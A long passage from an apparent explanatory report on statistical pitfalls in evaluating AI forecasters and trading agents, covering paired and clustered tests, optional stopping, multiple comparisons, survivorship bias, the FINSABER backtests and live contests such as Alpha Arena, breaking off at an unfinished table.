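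*ForecastBench* (2024), which describes a regularly updated forecasting test, gives the extreme case of one model beating another by the same tiny amount on every question. The confidence intervals around their averages may overlap almost completely, but a paired test will still find the difference. On the leaderboard that Kotawala examined, an unpaired comparison typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

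The paired calculation is easy to get wrong. In one example, Kotawala tried five formulas and software tools for planning a test. Three of them gave 515 questions after the usual correction for pairing, but the right answer was 1,028.

Traders can cancel some luck by comparing an agent's returns with an index fund's on the same days. Suppose both have returns with a yearly standard deviation of 16%, and a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the difference between their returns is then 7.2%, compared with 22.6% if they had traded in unrelated years. Detecting an edge of three percentage points a year would take about 45 years instead of 450. Card players can also cancel some luck by replaying the same deals with the seats swapped.

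### Why the sample is smaller than it looks

The rule assumes that each result adds new information, but the results of related questions partly overlap. Suppose a forecasting test has 200 questions, ten about each of 20 elections.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For groups of m questions, the effective sample size is

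n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 200 questions are equivalent to 200/3.7 ≈ 54 independent ones. Asking 20 questions about each election instead of ten would double the number of questions but raise the effective sample size only from 54 to 60. Asking ten questions about each of 40 elections would raise it to 108.

Qiu (2026) measured this effect on real tests in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. A small model answered sets of 100 school maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of its score across sets was 2.7 points when each set used 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when each set used ten variants of each of ten templates. In the ten-template case, the usual 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

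Coding tasks from the same software project have less in common, but Qiu estimates that 40 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks from two projects still provide only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Even a small correlation within groups of questions matters when the groups are large. Kotawala compared two models that were 6.6 points apart on a multiple-choice test with 14 subjects and about 860 questions per subject. Detecting the gap seemed to require only 432 questions. But the gap came mostly from certain subjects, and an intraclass correlation of 0.036 raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, which is more than the test contains.

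Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On one reading test, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But this method needs a reasonable number of groups. When all 40 of Qiu's coding tasks came from a single project, intervals from resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because one project can't show how much projects differ. Qiu got much better intervals by taking the correlation from earlier systems' results.

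Market regimes, long periods in which prices behave in a particular way, create the same difficulty for traders. A backtest covering three years of steadily rising prices has about 750 trading days but only one regime. Those days can't show how the agent would do in a crash, so the backtest has to include other regimes.

Overlapping holding periods also inflate the count. An agent that buys something every day and holds it for 20 trading days makes about 252 trades a year, but each shares 19 days with the next. The year contains only about 13 separate holding periods, so if the trades are in similar assets, a standard error based on 252 trades will be too small by a factor of about 4.5. Using the daily returns of the whole portfolio avoids counting the same day repeatedly. If those returns are still related over time, Ledoit and Wolf (2008) recommend a time-series bootstrap, which estimates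 uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results in blocks of consecutive days, so that the links between days are kept.

Running the same model repeatedly helps, but it doesn't add market history. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten cuts the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would only cut it to 6.6 points, because the test would still have the same 198 questions.

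In trading, market luck often affects results more than the model's own randomness does. The 5.2-point average gap that Wang found between paired runs suggests that the model's randomness has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If market luck has a standard deviation of eight points, the combined figure for a single run is 9.2, and averaging ten runs over the same period reduces it only to 8.1. Testers still have to include the model's randomness in their error calculations. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation in the model's answers, as the report acknowledges.

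### Error bars in small samples

The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which may not be true in a small sample. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The clustered and paired versions also did badly in small samples, as did an ordinary bootstrap.

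The usual formula for the standard error fails worst on a perfect score. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. For right-or-wrong answers, Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives that include the Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of plausible accuracies and update it with the data. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for the model with the perfect score, and from 49% to 94% for the forecaster who got eight out of ten.

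Miller is more willing than Bowyer and colleagues to use the normal approximation, but they disagree mostly about small tests. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands of questions and say there is no exact number at which it becomes safe. Returns and Brier differences need other small-sample corrections. With 12 monthly returns, for example, the cut-off for significance rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.20, even if the returns are normally distributed.

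### "Not significantly different" is not "equal"

Suppose an agent's Brier score is 0.01 worse than an expert's on 100 shared questions, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.019 in the agent's favour to 0.039 in the expert's. The difference is not significant, but the expert could be ahead by more than the published gap between superforecasters and the general public. If a non-significant difference counted as a match, anyone could claim that AI had matched the experts by running a test too small to detect a difference.

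*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested whether models did better on original problems than on altered versions, which could mean they had seen the originals before. It detected no advantage, but cautions that it could have missed one smaller than about two points because its paired intervals typically extended about two points on either side.

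To show that two forecasters are about equal, the tester needs an equivalence test. Before seeing any results, the tester chooses a margin, which is the largest gap that would not matter. The tester then usually runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the agent is worse than the other forecaster by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than that. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

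If the two forecasters are exactly equal, 80% power requires about 8.56 × σ²/margin² questions. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a margin of 0.01, that is about 1,930. If the agent is 0.005 worse, still inside the margin, the number rises to about 5,560 because the result has less room to vary before it falls outside the margin. Showing only that the agent is not worse by more than 0.01 takes about 1,390 questions if the two are equal.

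A sensible margin depends on what the forecasts are for, and it has to be fixed in advance because almost any result can pass if the margin is wide enough. With a margin of 0.03, for example, the general public would count as equivalent to superforecasters in a large enough test.

In trading, there is usually too little data to show that two strategies are equivalent. The returns of the agent and index fund above differ by 7.2 points in a typical year, so it would take about 110 years of data to show that their average returns are within two points of each other.

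### Stopping at a good moment

Live leaderboards create another problem, because people can check them every day and choose when to report a result. A 5% test has a 5% false-positive rate only if the tester checks once, at a time chosen in advance. If there is no real difference and the tester checks at five equally spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. With ten checks it is 19%, and with 20 it is 25%. A tester who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to find a significant result eventually.

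The simplest solution is to fix the end date or the number of questions beforehand. Anytime-valid methods let people keep checking the results as they come in, but require stronger evidence. One way to understand these methods is as a series of bets against the idea that the agent has no skill.

For example, suppose a tester scores a forecaster on yes-or-no questions with imaginary money, starting at $1. The tester multiplies the money by 1.4 after each right answer and by 0.6 after each wrong one. If the forecaster is only guessing, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every question and stop as soon as the money reaches $20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

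Eight right answers out of ten turn the $1 into only $5.31, and nine turn it into $12.40. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 70% needs just under 40 questions on average to reach $20. These multipliers are ideal for 70% accuracy, so a tester who doesn't know how skilled the forecaster is will usually need more data.

Kotawala estimates that, for a leaderboard with 12,032 questions, allowing for continuous monitoring multiplies the required sample by 2.15. Under this stricter test, the difference between one pair of models was no longer significant, despite an ordinary p-value of 0.00006. That is a lot of extra data to require for a one-off test, but it is more reasonable for a leaderboard that people read every day.

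The same idea works for probability forecasts. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) develops confidence sequences, which are intervals updated as data arrives that have a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the test. It applies them to the difference in Brier score between the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas odds over 25,165 baseball games. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends these methods to several forecasters, keeping a running list of those that could still be the best.

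## How do selection and survivorship produce winners without skill?

Testing many agents once raises the chance of a false positive, just as testing one agent many times does. If 20 traders with no skill each take a test with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%. People who hear only about the trader who passed will see an impressive p-value without knowing that 19 others were tested.

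### The best of many traders

A trader's annual Sharpe ratio, measured over one year, has a standard error of about 1. By the formula given earlier, 252 daily returns from a trader with no skill give a daily Sharpe ratio with a standard error of 1/√252, and converting the ratio to annual terms multiplies this by √252. The standard error is 2 after three months and 0.5 after four years.

If N traders have no skill and their results are independent, the best of them will on average have a one-year Sharpe ratio of about

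(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(eN))

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 100 traders, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) compares the formula with 10,000 simulated groups of 100 strategies, in which the best strategy in each group averaged 2.50.

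| Traders without skill | Expected one-year Sharpe ratio of the best | Chance that at least one has p ≤ 0.05 | Ratio needed to pass a Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.30 | 26% | 2.39 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 64% | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 99% | 3.29 |
| 500 | 3.05 | over 99.9% | 3.72 |

Going from 100 traders to 500 raises the best ratio by only about 0.5 on average, so a rough count of the contestants is often good enough. The length of the contest matters more. Over three months, all the ratios in the table double, and the best of six traders without skill would average 2.6. The first season of Alpha Arena, a live trading contest, had six AI models and lasted a few weeks, so luck could have raised its leaders' ratios even more.

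The table overstates the problem if the traders trade alike, as agents that read the same news often do. If every pair of traders has a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected lead over the average trader shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 would lead by 1.27 instead of 2.53. Shared luck, such as a rising market, can still make the whole group look good, which is another reason to subtract a benchmark's returns first.

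### Correcting for the number of tries

In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu describe a researcher who tests whether any of 100 variables explain some new data. A t-ratio of 2 would be significant if the researcher had tested only one variable, but with 100 variables a few should reach it by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each p-value must be 0.0005 or less, which for a one-sided test means 3.29 standard errors instead of 1.645. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, however the tests are related. Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, notes that the method works for millions of strategies and doesn't require storing their past returns. The correction is stricter than necessary when the strategies are similar, because 100 similar strategies amount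 to far fewer than 100 separate tries.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false winners but limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, where q is the chosen rate and m is the number of tests. The results with the k smallest p-values pass.

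Suppose the five smallest p-values out of 100 are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028, 0.0039 and 0.012, and the rest are much larger. With a false discovery rate of 10%, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005, so four strategies pass. Only the first would pass a Bonferroni correction. The method assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. Its guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so the top strategy could still be a false one. The method suits large sets of comparisons such as the 527 simultaneous tests on ForecastBench, where about 26 would be significant at the 5% level if none of the differences were real.

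The economist Halbert White's reality check tests whether the best of many strategies really beats a benchmark. The tester subtracts the benchmark's daily return from each strategy's and records the highest average difference. A program then shifts each strategy's differences to average zero, builds an artificial history from randomly drawn blocks of days, and records the highest average again. It uses the same days for every strategy, which preserves the correlations between them. After thousands of repeats, the p-value is the share of artificial histories whose highest average is at least as high as the real one.

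This method works well for related strategies and for returns that are related over time, but Pav considers it too slow for hundreds or thousands of strategies. It also assumes that past days are representative, and it needs the daily returns of every strategy tried, including the ones the researcher abandoned.

Pav proposes another test, which takes into account that the winner had to beat the runner-up. For independent strategies, the p-value is the chance that an unskilled trader scores at least as high as the winner, divided by the chance that an unskilled trader scores at least as high as the runner-up. If the winner is 3.0 standard errors above zero and the runner-up 1.5, the p-value is 0.00135/0.0668 = 0.02. If the runner-up is at 2.9, it rises to 0.72. The test can therefore miss the skill of two equally good traders, which fits Pav's finding that it has low power when the strategies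 are about equally good.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a Sharpe ratio for both the number of strategies tried and the shape of the returns. The method raises the bar from zero to the ratio that the luckiest of the tried strategies should reach:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((measured ratio − bar)/standard error)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The bar is the expected maximum from the formula above, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried.

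One example in the blog post is a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, about five years. It was the best of 100 strategies, whose Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5, so the bar is √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79. The returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, so the standard error is 0.56, compared with about 0.45 for normal returns. The strategy is therefore (2.5 − 1.79)/0.56 ≈ 1.28 standard errors above the bar, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90. If it had been the only strategy tried, it would have been 4.5 standard errors above zero.

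The 0.90 means that a strategy with a true ratio of 1.79 would show a ratio of 2.5 or more about 10% of the time. The post presents it as a 90% chance that the strategy makes money, which is the misreading of p-values described earlier and one of the five common errors listed by López de Prado and colleagues.

The result depends heavily on an honest count of the strategies tried. If the researcher had reported only ten of them, the bar would fall to 1.11 and the deflated ratio would rise to 0.994. Similar strategies should each count as less than one try, so researchers often group them and count the groups.

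The bar can also be too high. Over 1,250 days, luck alone would give the ratios of unskilled strategies a variance of about 0.2. The variance in the example is 0.5, so some strategies may really have been better than others, but the method attributes those differences to luck too. With a variance of 0.2, the bar would be 1.14 and the deflated ratio 0.993.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues say that researchers with five years of daily data should try no more than 45 variations of a strategy. With that many, the formula for the expected maximum predicts that the best variation will reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck, even if none has any skill. They add that researchers typically don't report how many variations they tried, so many published investment models are probably false positives.

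### Funds that closed

Losers sometimes drop out of the data before anyone analyzes it. Suppose many funds have no skill, and each beats or trails the market by five points a year with equal probability. Every fund that trails in the first year closes. Over two years, the surviving funds beat the market by an average of 2.5 points a year, because they all beat it by five points in the first year and matched it on average in the second.

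Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, measured this effect by following every fund in their data that existed at the end of 1976. When one fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. In a review of AI trading systems, *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) quote the 1996 estimate of the bias as 0.9% a year. The figure depends on the method and the period. According to Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Elton and colleagues' estimates ranged from zero to 2%, while other researchers found 0.8% and 1.4%.

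A later study of the same name by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues covered 2,071 US share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 disappeared. Those funds had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The bias from leaving them out was 0.07% a year in one-year samples, but about 1% in samples longer than 15 years. Funds tend to close after several poor years, so a longer sample of survivors leaves out more of the bad results. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, by the fund manager Dimensional, put the bias in the median fund's alpha at 0.60% a year for 1991–2020.

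Survivorship can also hide skill. Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out closed funds weakens the evidence that good and bad performance persist. A fund that starts poorly stays in the data only if it recovers, so the surviving early losers seem to catch up.

Adding the closed funds back can create the opposite error. In the example above, each closed fund has a record of −5 points and the survivors average +2.5, so the average over all the funds is −1.25, even though none of them has negative skill. The closed funds had no second year in which their bad luck could even out. *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2013) describes research by the economist Juhani Linnainmaa, who argues that the usual corrections understate fund alphas in this way. In the example, averaging the funds that are open in each year, and then averaging the years, gives the correct answer of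 zero. The same applies to a contest that switches off AI agents after a large loss.

### Companies and agents that disappeared

A backtest can contain survivorship bias even if it includes every trader. If it lets an agent choose among today's members of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, it leaves out companies that went bankrupt or shrank too much to stay in the index. It also includes companies that joined the index only because their shares later did well. An agent choosing at random from today's list would probably beat one choosing at random from the list that existed at the time.

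Many tests of AI trading agents make the problem worse by using only a few famous companies. Tesla and Amazon are popular test cases partly because their shares have risen so much. Nguyen and Pham argue that the bias in tests on individual shares is larger than the 0.9% for funds.

Losing agents, prompts and test periods are hardest to trace when nobody published them. Nguyen and Pham list the number of agents, rounds of debate, memory settings, prompts and test dates among the things a developer can adjust. Combining three team sizes, three debate lengths, three memory settings and four prompts gives 108 versions. If none had any skill and their results were independent, the best would show a Sharpe ratio of about 3.6 over six months. Versions of one agent usually trade alike, so the real figure would be lower, but outsiders can't calculate it without the other 107 results.

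Whole seasons of a contest can go unreported in the same way. An organiser who runs four seasons and publicises only the most exciting one has selected the result, even if every trade in that season was real.

### FINSABER: two decades instead of six months

The most thorough test of these problems in AI trading uses FINSABER, a backtesting system first released in May 2025. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to re-examine two well-known agents. FinMem is a language model with a layered memory for market information, and FinAgent adds tools and more types of data. The original tests of both agents covered about six months and five or six assets.

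The researchers first used four stocks from FinMem's original test over the same period, October 2022 to April 2023. They charged a commission of $0.0049 per share, with a $0.99 minimum per order. FinMem's reported gain on Tesla had been 61.8%. In the rerun, it gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o, while holding the shares lost 20.5%. On Netflix, holding the shares gained 43.1%, more than either agent.

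A longer test on the same stocks covered 2004–2024, or as much of that period as the data allowed. FinAgent and FinMem still had higher average returns on Tesla than buying and holding. On Netflix, holding returned 23.9% a year, compared with 16.8% for FinAgent and 12.6% for FinMem. But all four companies were famous successes, so this test still had survivorship bias.

The main test removed that bias by starting each one-year period with the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later left the stock market. Four rules chose the stocks:

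- **Random five:** five companies at random.
- **Momentum:** the shares that had risen most over the past 100 trading days, leaving out the latest 21.
- **Low volatility:** the shares whose prices had recently varied least.
- **FinCon's selection agent:** shares with high past Sharpe ratios and low correlations with other shares. FinCon is another AI trading system.

Each rule selected between 63 and 91 different companies over the two decades. Every trading strategy then decided when to buy and sell each selected stock, without betting on falling prices, and the researchers averaged the results across stocks.

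| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, random five | Yearly return, random five | Sharpe ratio, momentum | Yearly return, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA, a classical statistical forecast | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| A fixed price-band rule | 0.23 | 5.1% | 0.20 | 4.3% |
| PPO, a program trained by trial and error | 0.18 | 3.3% | 0.19 | 1.9% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |
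| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |

FinAgent had the highest return on momentum stocks, but its results varied so much that its Sharpe ratio was well below that of buying and holding. On low-volatility stocks, its Sharpe ratio was 0.24, compared with 0.70 for buying and holding.

Li and colleagues compared each agent with buying and holding under three of the selection rules, and all six differences were significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for six tests lowers the cut-off to 0.0083, and all the differences still pass except FinAgent's on momentum stocks, which has a p-value of 0.012. The p-values may be somewhat too small, because stocks tend to rise and fall together in any one year.

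The researchers also grouped the years by how the market did. In years when the index rose by at least 20%, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In years when it fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97 respectively. The researchers conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones. The evidence about falling markets is weak, because 2008 is the only year in the data with a fall that large (2022 just misses the cut-off).

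The language models may have learned some of these share prices in training, but that should have helped them. Li and colleagues also left the classical rules at standard settings, so better-tuned rules might have won by more. The main limit is that the long tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind the models of late 2026. FINSABER is therefore better evidence about how selective tests mislead than about what current agents can do.

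### A gain that became a loss

FinMem's result on Microsoft shares is a popular example of how fragile these tests are. Its developers reported a gain of 23.26% for October 2022 to April 2023. Another test, which Nguyen and Pham say came from FINSABER, ended in June 2023 and showed a loss of 22.04%. They attribute the reversal to the slightly different period and the inclusion of trading costs.

That explanation doesn't hold up. Li and colleagues copied the loss from the paper that introduced FinCon, and they don't say that it includes costs. The two extra months can't explain the loss either. An account that was up 23.26% in April would have had to lose 37% of its value by June to end down 22.04%, but the largest fall from a peak in the second test was 29.4%. FinMem must already have been trading differently before April.

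Microsoft's shares rose during both periods, by 21.2% and 32.6%. When Li and colleagues reran the original period with commissions, FinMem lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o. FinMem's result on a single stock therefore seems to vary greatly with the model and set-up, so a single reported run is one draw from a wide range of possible results.

### Returns before costs

Trading costs matter even though they may not explain the Microsoft result. Nguyen and Pham reviewed 12 multi-agent trading systems, plus FinMem and FinAgent. Eight of the 14 had published trading results, and none of them explicitly modelled trading costs. Their published returns included 405% over three years for HedgeAgents, 114% over about 18 months for FinCon and 52.8% for ContestTrade.

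Nguyen and Pham put the cost of buying and later selling a share at 0.1% to 0.2% of its price. An agent that does this with its whole account every trading day loses 22% to 40% of the account to costs in a year. If HedgeAgents had traded that often, its 405% return would have shrunk to 137% at the lower cost and to 11% at the higher one. It may have traded much less often, but we can't tell from a return before costs how much would be left after them.

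The review also scored the eight systems on five standards: avoiding leaks from the model's training data, using the companies available at the time, testing several separate periods, subtracting costs, and covering different kinds of market. No system met more than two. TradingAgents, which met one, reported Sharpe ratios of 5.6 to 8.2 from three months of trading in three stocks. The standard error for a test that short is about 2, so the best of 100 traders without skill would reach about 5.1. The market also did well during the test period.

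FINSABER counts commissions but doesn't mention the gap between buying and selling prices or the way large orders move prices, so its results for frequent traders could still be too good. FinMem spent five to nine times as much on commissions as FinAgent, relative to its size, so including these other costs would probably lower its results more than FinAgent's.

### Can the corrections be too strict?

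A correction that removes lucky winners will remove some skilled ones too. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and a four-year record has a 64% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test. If the trader is one of 100 and the test uses a Bonferroni correction, the chance falls to 10%. Reaching 80% power would take about 17 years of data with the correction and six without it.

Economists have long debated this problem in studies of mutual funds. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) set every fund's alpha to zero, created 10,000 artificial histories by drawing months at random, and compared the spread of results with the real spread. After fees, few funds seemed skilled enough to cover their costs. Before fees, there were more very good and very bad records than luck could explain. The method can therefore detect skill in a group even when it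 can't identify the skilled funds.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many funds had skill. Suppose 40 out of 100 funds have two-sided p-values above 0.5. Funds with zero alpha should have p-values that high half the time, so about 80 of the funds probably have zero alpha. At a 10% significance level, about 5% of those 80, or four funds, should look significantly good by luck. If nine funds do, about five are probably skilled. They applied this method to US funds and found that about 75% had zero alpha after expenses. Almost none were skilled by 2006, although a significant share had been before 1996.

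The method assumes that skilled funds rarely have high p-values, which is doubtful when returns are noisy. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) simulated funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year and found that the method classified 65% of them as having zero alpha. Barras and colleagues replied that the figure was 32% with data up to 2018 and different assumptions. Even at that rate, the method misses about a third of funds whose alphas are large enough to matter to investors.

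The same caution applies to FINSABER, in which Li and colleagues conclude that the agents lack genuine skill because none of their alphas was significant. But FinAgent's alpha on momentum stocks was 6.6% a year with a p-value of 0.35, which implies a standard error of about seven points. An agent would have needed a true alpha of nearly 20% a year to have an 80% chance of passing that test. The evidence that the agents did worse than buying and holding is much stronger than the evidence that they had no skill.

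New data can recover much of the lost power. If the tester picks the top performer of 100 traders and then tests only that one on a later period, no correction for multiple tests is necessary. If the tester picked the trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, that trader would again have a 64% chance of passing after four more years. Often the tester will have picked a different trader, because tournament winners are frequently not the best entrants.

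## Do AI trading agents beat simple strategies?

Some AI trading agents have beaten an index fund or a standard mix of shares and bonds, but luck, market exposure or look-ahead could explain each of the best-known results. Live contests rule out look-ahead and show how agents behave with real money, but most are far too short to measure skill. Backtests can cover longer periods, and in the most careful ones, language models have picked shares about as well as chance.

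### Alpha Arena

The start-up Nof1 ran the first season of its trading contest, Alpha Arena, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. It gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency perpetual futures without human help. These futures are contracts for betting on a rise or fall in price, usually with borrowed money.

Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model its account status and recent prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies. The model then chose whether to open, hold or close a position. All six models had the same instructions and received no news, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. They could take positions worth up to 20 times the money behind them, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

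| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −62.7% |

The balances are calculated from the gains and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* has different figures for the four losers but the same two winners. Together the models lost 28% of their money, and four of the six would have done better by not trading. A trader who held Bitcoin would have roughly broken even, according to 80eight's *It turns out AI trading bots behave just like humans*.

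One trade that Nof1 describes shows how much leverage, or trading with borrowed money, can increase the effect of luck. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 in its account and bought about $67,000 of Bitcoin exposure. Bitcoin rose 2.6% in the next 16 hours. The account grew to $12,296, mostly because of that trade, but the model finished the contest down 31%.

Trading fees also reduced returns. Qwen3-Max paid $1,654 in fees, a sixth of its starting money. Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades, but this was less than a quarter of its loss, so most of the loss came from the trades themselves.

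Nof1 had warned that "early successes may be the result of luck" and listed the contest's short period and small sample among its flaws. It had also seen the rankings change between trial runs. By the formula given earlier, a 17-day contest has 80% power only if the trader's annual Sharpe ratio is about 13 or higher.

### Random traders in the same market

The results looked much better halfway through. By 27 October, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In the blog post *Zero alpha* (2025), Magnus Ross tested how often a trader with no skill would do that well. Ross simulated traders that bought and sold the same assets at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. About 10% of them matched the best model's profit.

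That gives a p-value of about 0.10 for a single trader, but six models were competing. If six random traders were independent, there would be a 1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47% chance that at least one would match the leader. The real chance is probably lower, because cryptocurrency prices tend to move together and traders who hold the same coins share their luck. But people tend to notice a leader on its best day, which makes a lucky streak easier to find.

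Prices then turned, and the lead mostly disappeared. Ross compared the final balances with the simulated ones and concluded that none of the six models had beaten random trading.

### Later contests

Alpha Arena's next round, season 1.5, ran for about two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track the Nasdaq 100 index and the shares of six technology companies, including Tesla and Nvidia. Nof1 ran four versions at the same time: an ordinary one, a second with strict limits on losses, a third in which the models could see their rivals' results, and a fourth with maximum leverage. Each model had $10,000 in each version.

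The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six made a profit, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). If each account had an independent 50% chance of making a profit, six or fewer would do so in about one in 3,700 contests. But the accounts traded the same seven assets over the same two weeks, so this result is much weaker evidence than 32 independent tests would be.

The best result was Grok 4.20's gain of 34.6% in the version that showed the models their rivals' results. Sina reports that Grok's average over all four versions was 12.1%. The average is a fairer figure because it includes every version, not just the best one. In the version Grok won, it made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. A Qwen model had won the first season with only 43 trades, so a model's trading habits in one contest may be of little use for predicting the next.

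Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to make it longer and add comparisons with buy-and-hold and a simple momentum rule.

ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle has tracked 11 arenas in which AI models trade. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. The medians are more informative because we would expect at least one of several models to profit by luck.

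HKU Business School in Hong Kong began a longer contest in April 2026. Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded currencies, precious metals and a share index. After six weeks, results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, according to the school's *Testing AI in the Real World*.

Ten traders with no skill could easily produce a range that large. The gap between the best and worst of ten independent, normally distributed results averages about 3.1 standard deviations, so we would expect a 25-point gap if returns over six weeks had a standard deviation of about eight points. That is equivalent to about 24% a year, which is ordinary for a single company's shares.

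HKU Business School also notes that the models best at reasoning tests weren't always the best traders. With this much noise, we would expect reasoning scores and trading results to match poorly even if better reasoning did lead to better trading.

Much larger groups of agents have also failed to show an edge. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two groups run by the same developers, who had little reason to understate their agents' success. In February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded small cryptocurrencies with their users' money for 21 days. From June to August, another group traded perpetual futures, mostly with simulated money. Neither group could predict the direction of prices, and the second lost money and did worse than a matched group of retail traders.

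Trading options, which give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price, has been no easier for AI agents. *LiveOption* (2026) found that the typical return was negative in every task, including trading around company earnings and trading options that expire the same day. Only one difference between models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Splitting returns into exposure and skill

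Unlike a live arena, a backtest can run the same agent many times. Wang built a backtest called rta-bench-1 to find out where agents' returns come from. It covers three periods in the US stock market: most of 2026 (when prices rose), the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020.

The six models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model, to mid-size commercial models. Each started with $100,000 and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large US companies, but couldn't borrow money or bet on prices falling. After every fifth trading day, the model received prices, indicators and headlines and placed its orders. The program filled them at the next day's opening price and charged trading costs.

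Wang ran each period both with real company names and "blind". In a blind run, codes replaced the names, day numbers replaced the dates, and every share price started at 100. Blinding made it harder for a model to recognise the period and recall what happened next. Repeats with different random seeds brought the total to 91 runs.

To separate exposure from skill, Wang fitted this equation to each run's daily returns:

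agent − bills = α + β₁(market − bills) + β₂(small − market) + β₃(growth − market) + β₄(winners − losers) + error

Here "bills" is the return on short-term government debt, "market" is a fund that tracks the S&P 500, "small" is small companies, and "growth" is the Nasdaq 100. The last factor is the return of recent winners minus the return of recent losers. The fitted β values measure how strongly the agent's account moved with each factor. An investor could have earned the β terms by holding the factors directly, so only α (alpha) could reflect skill in choosing shares.

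The table shows average returns in the blind runs.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
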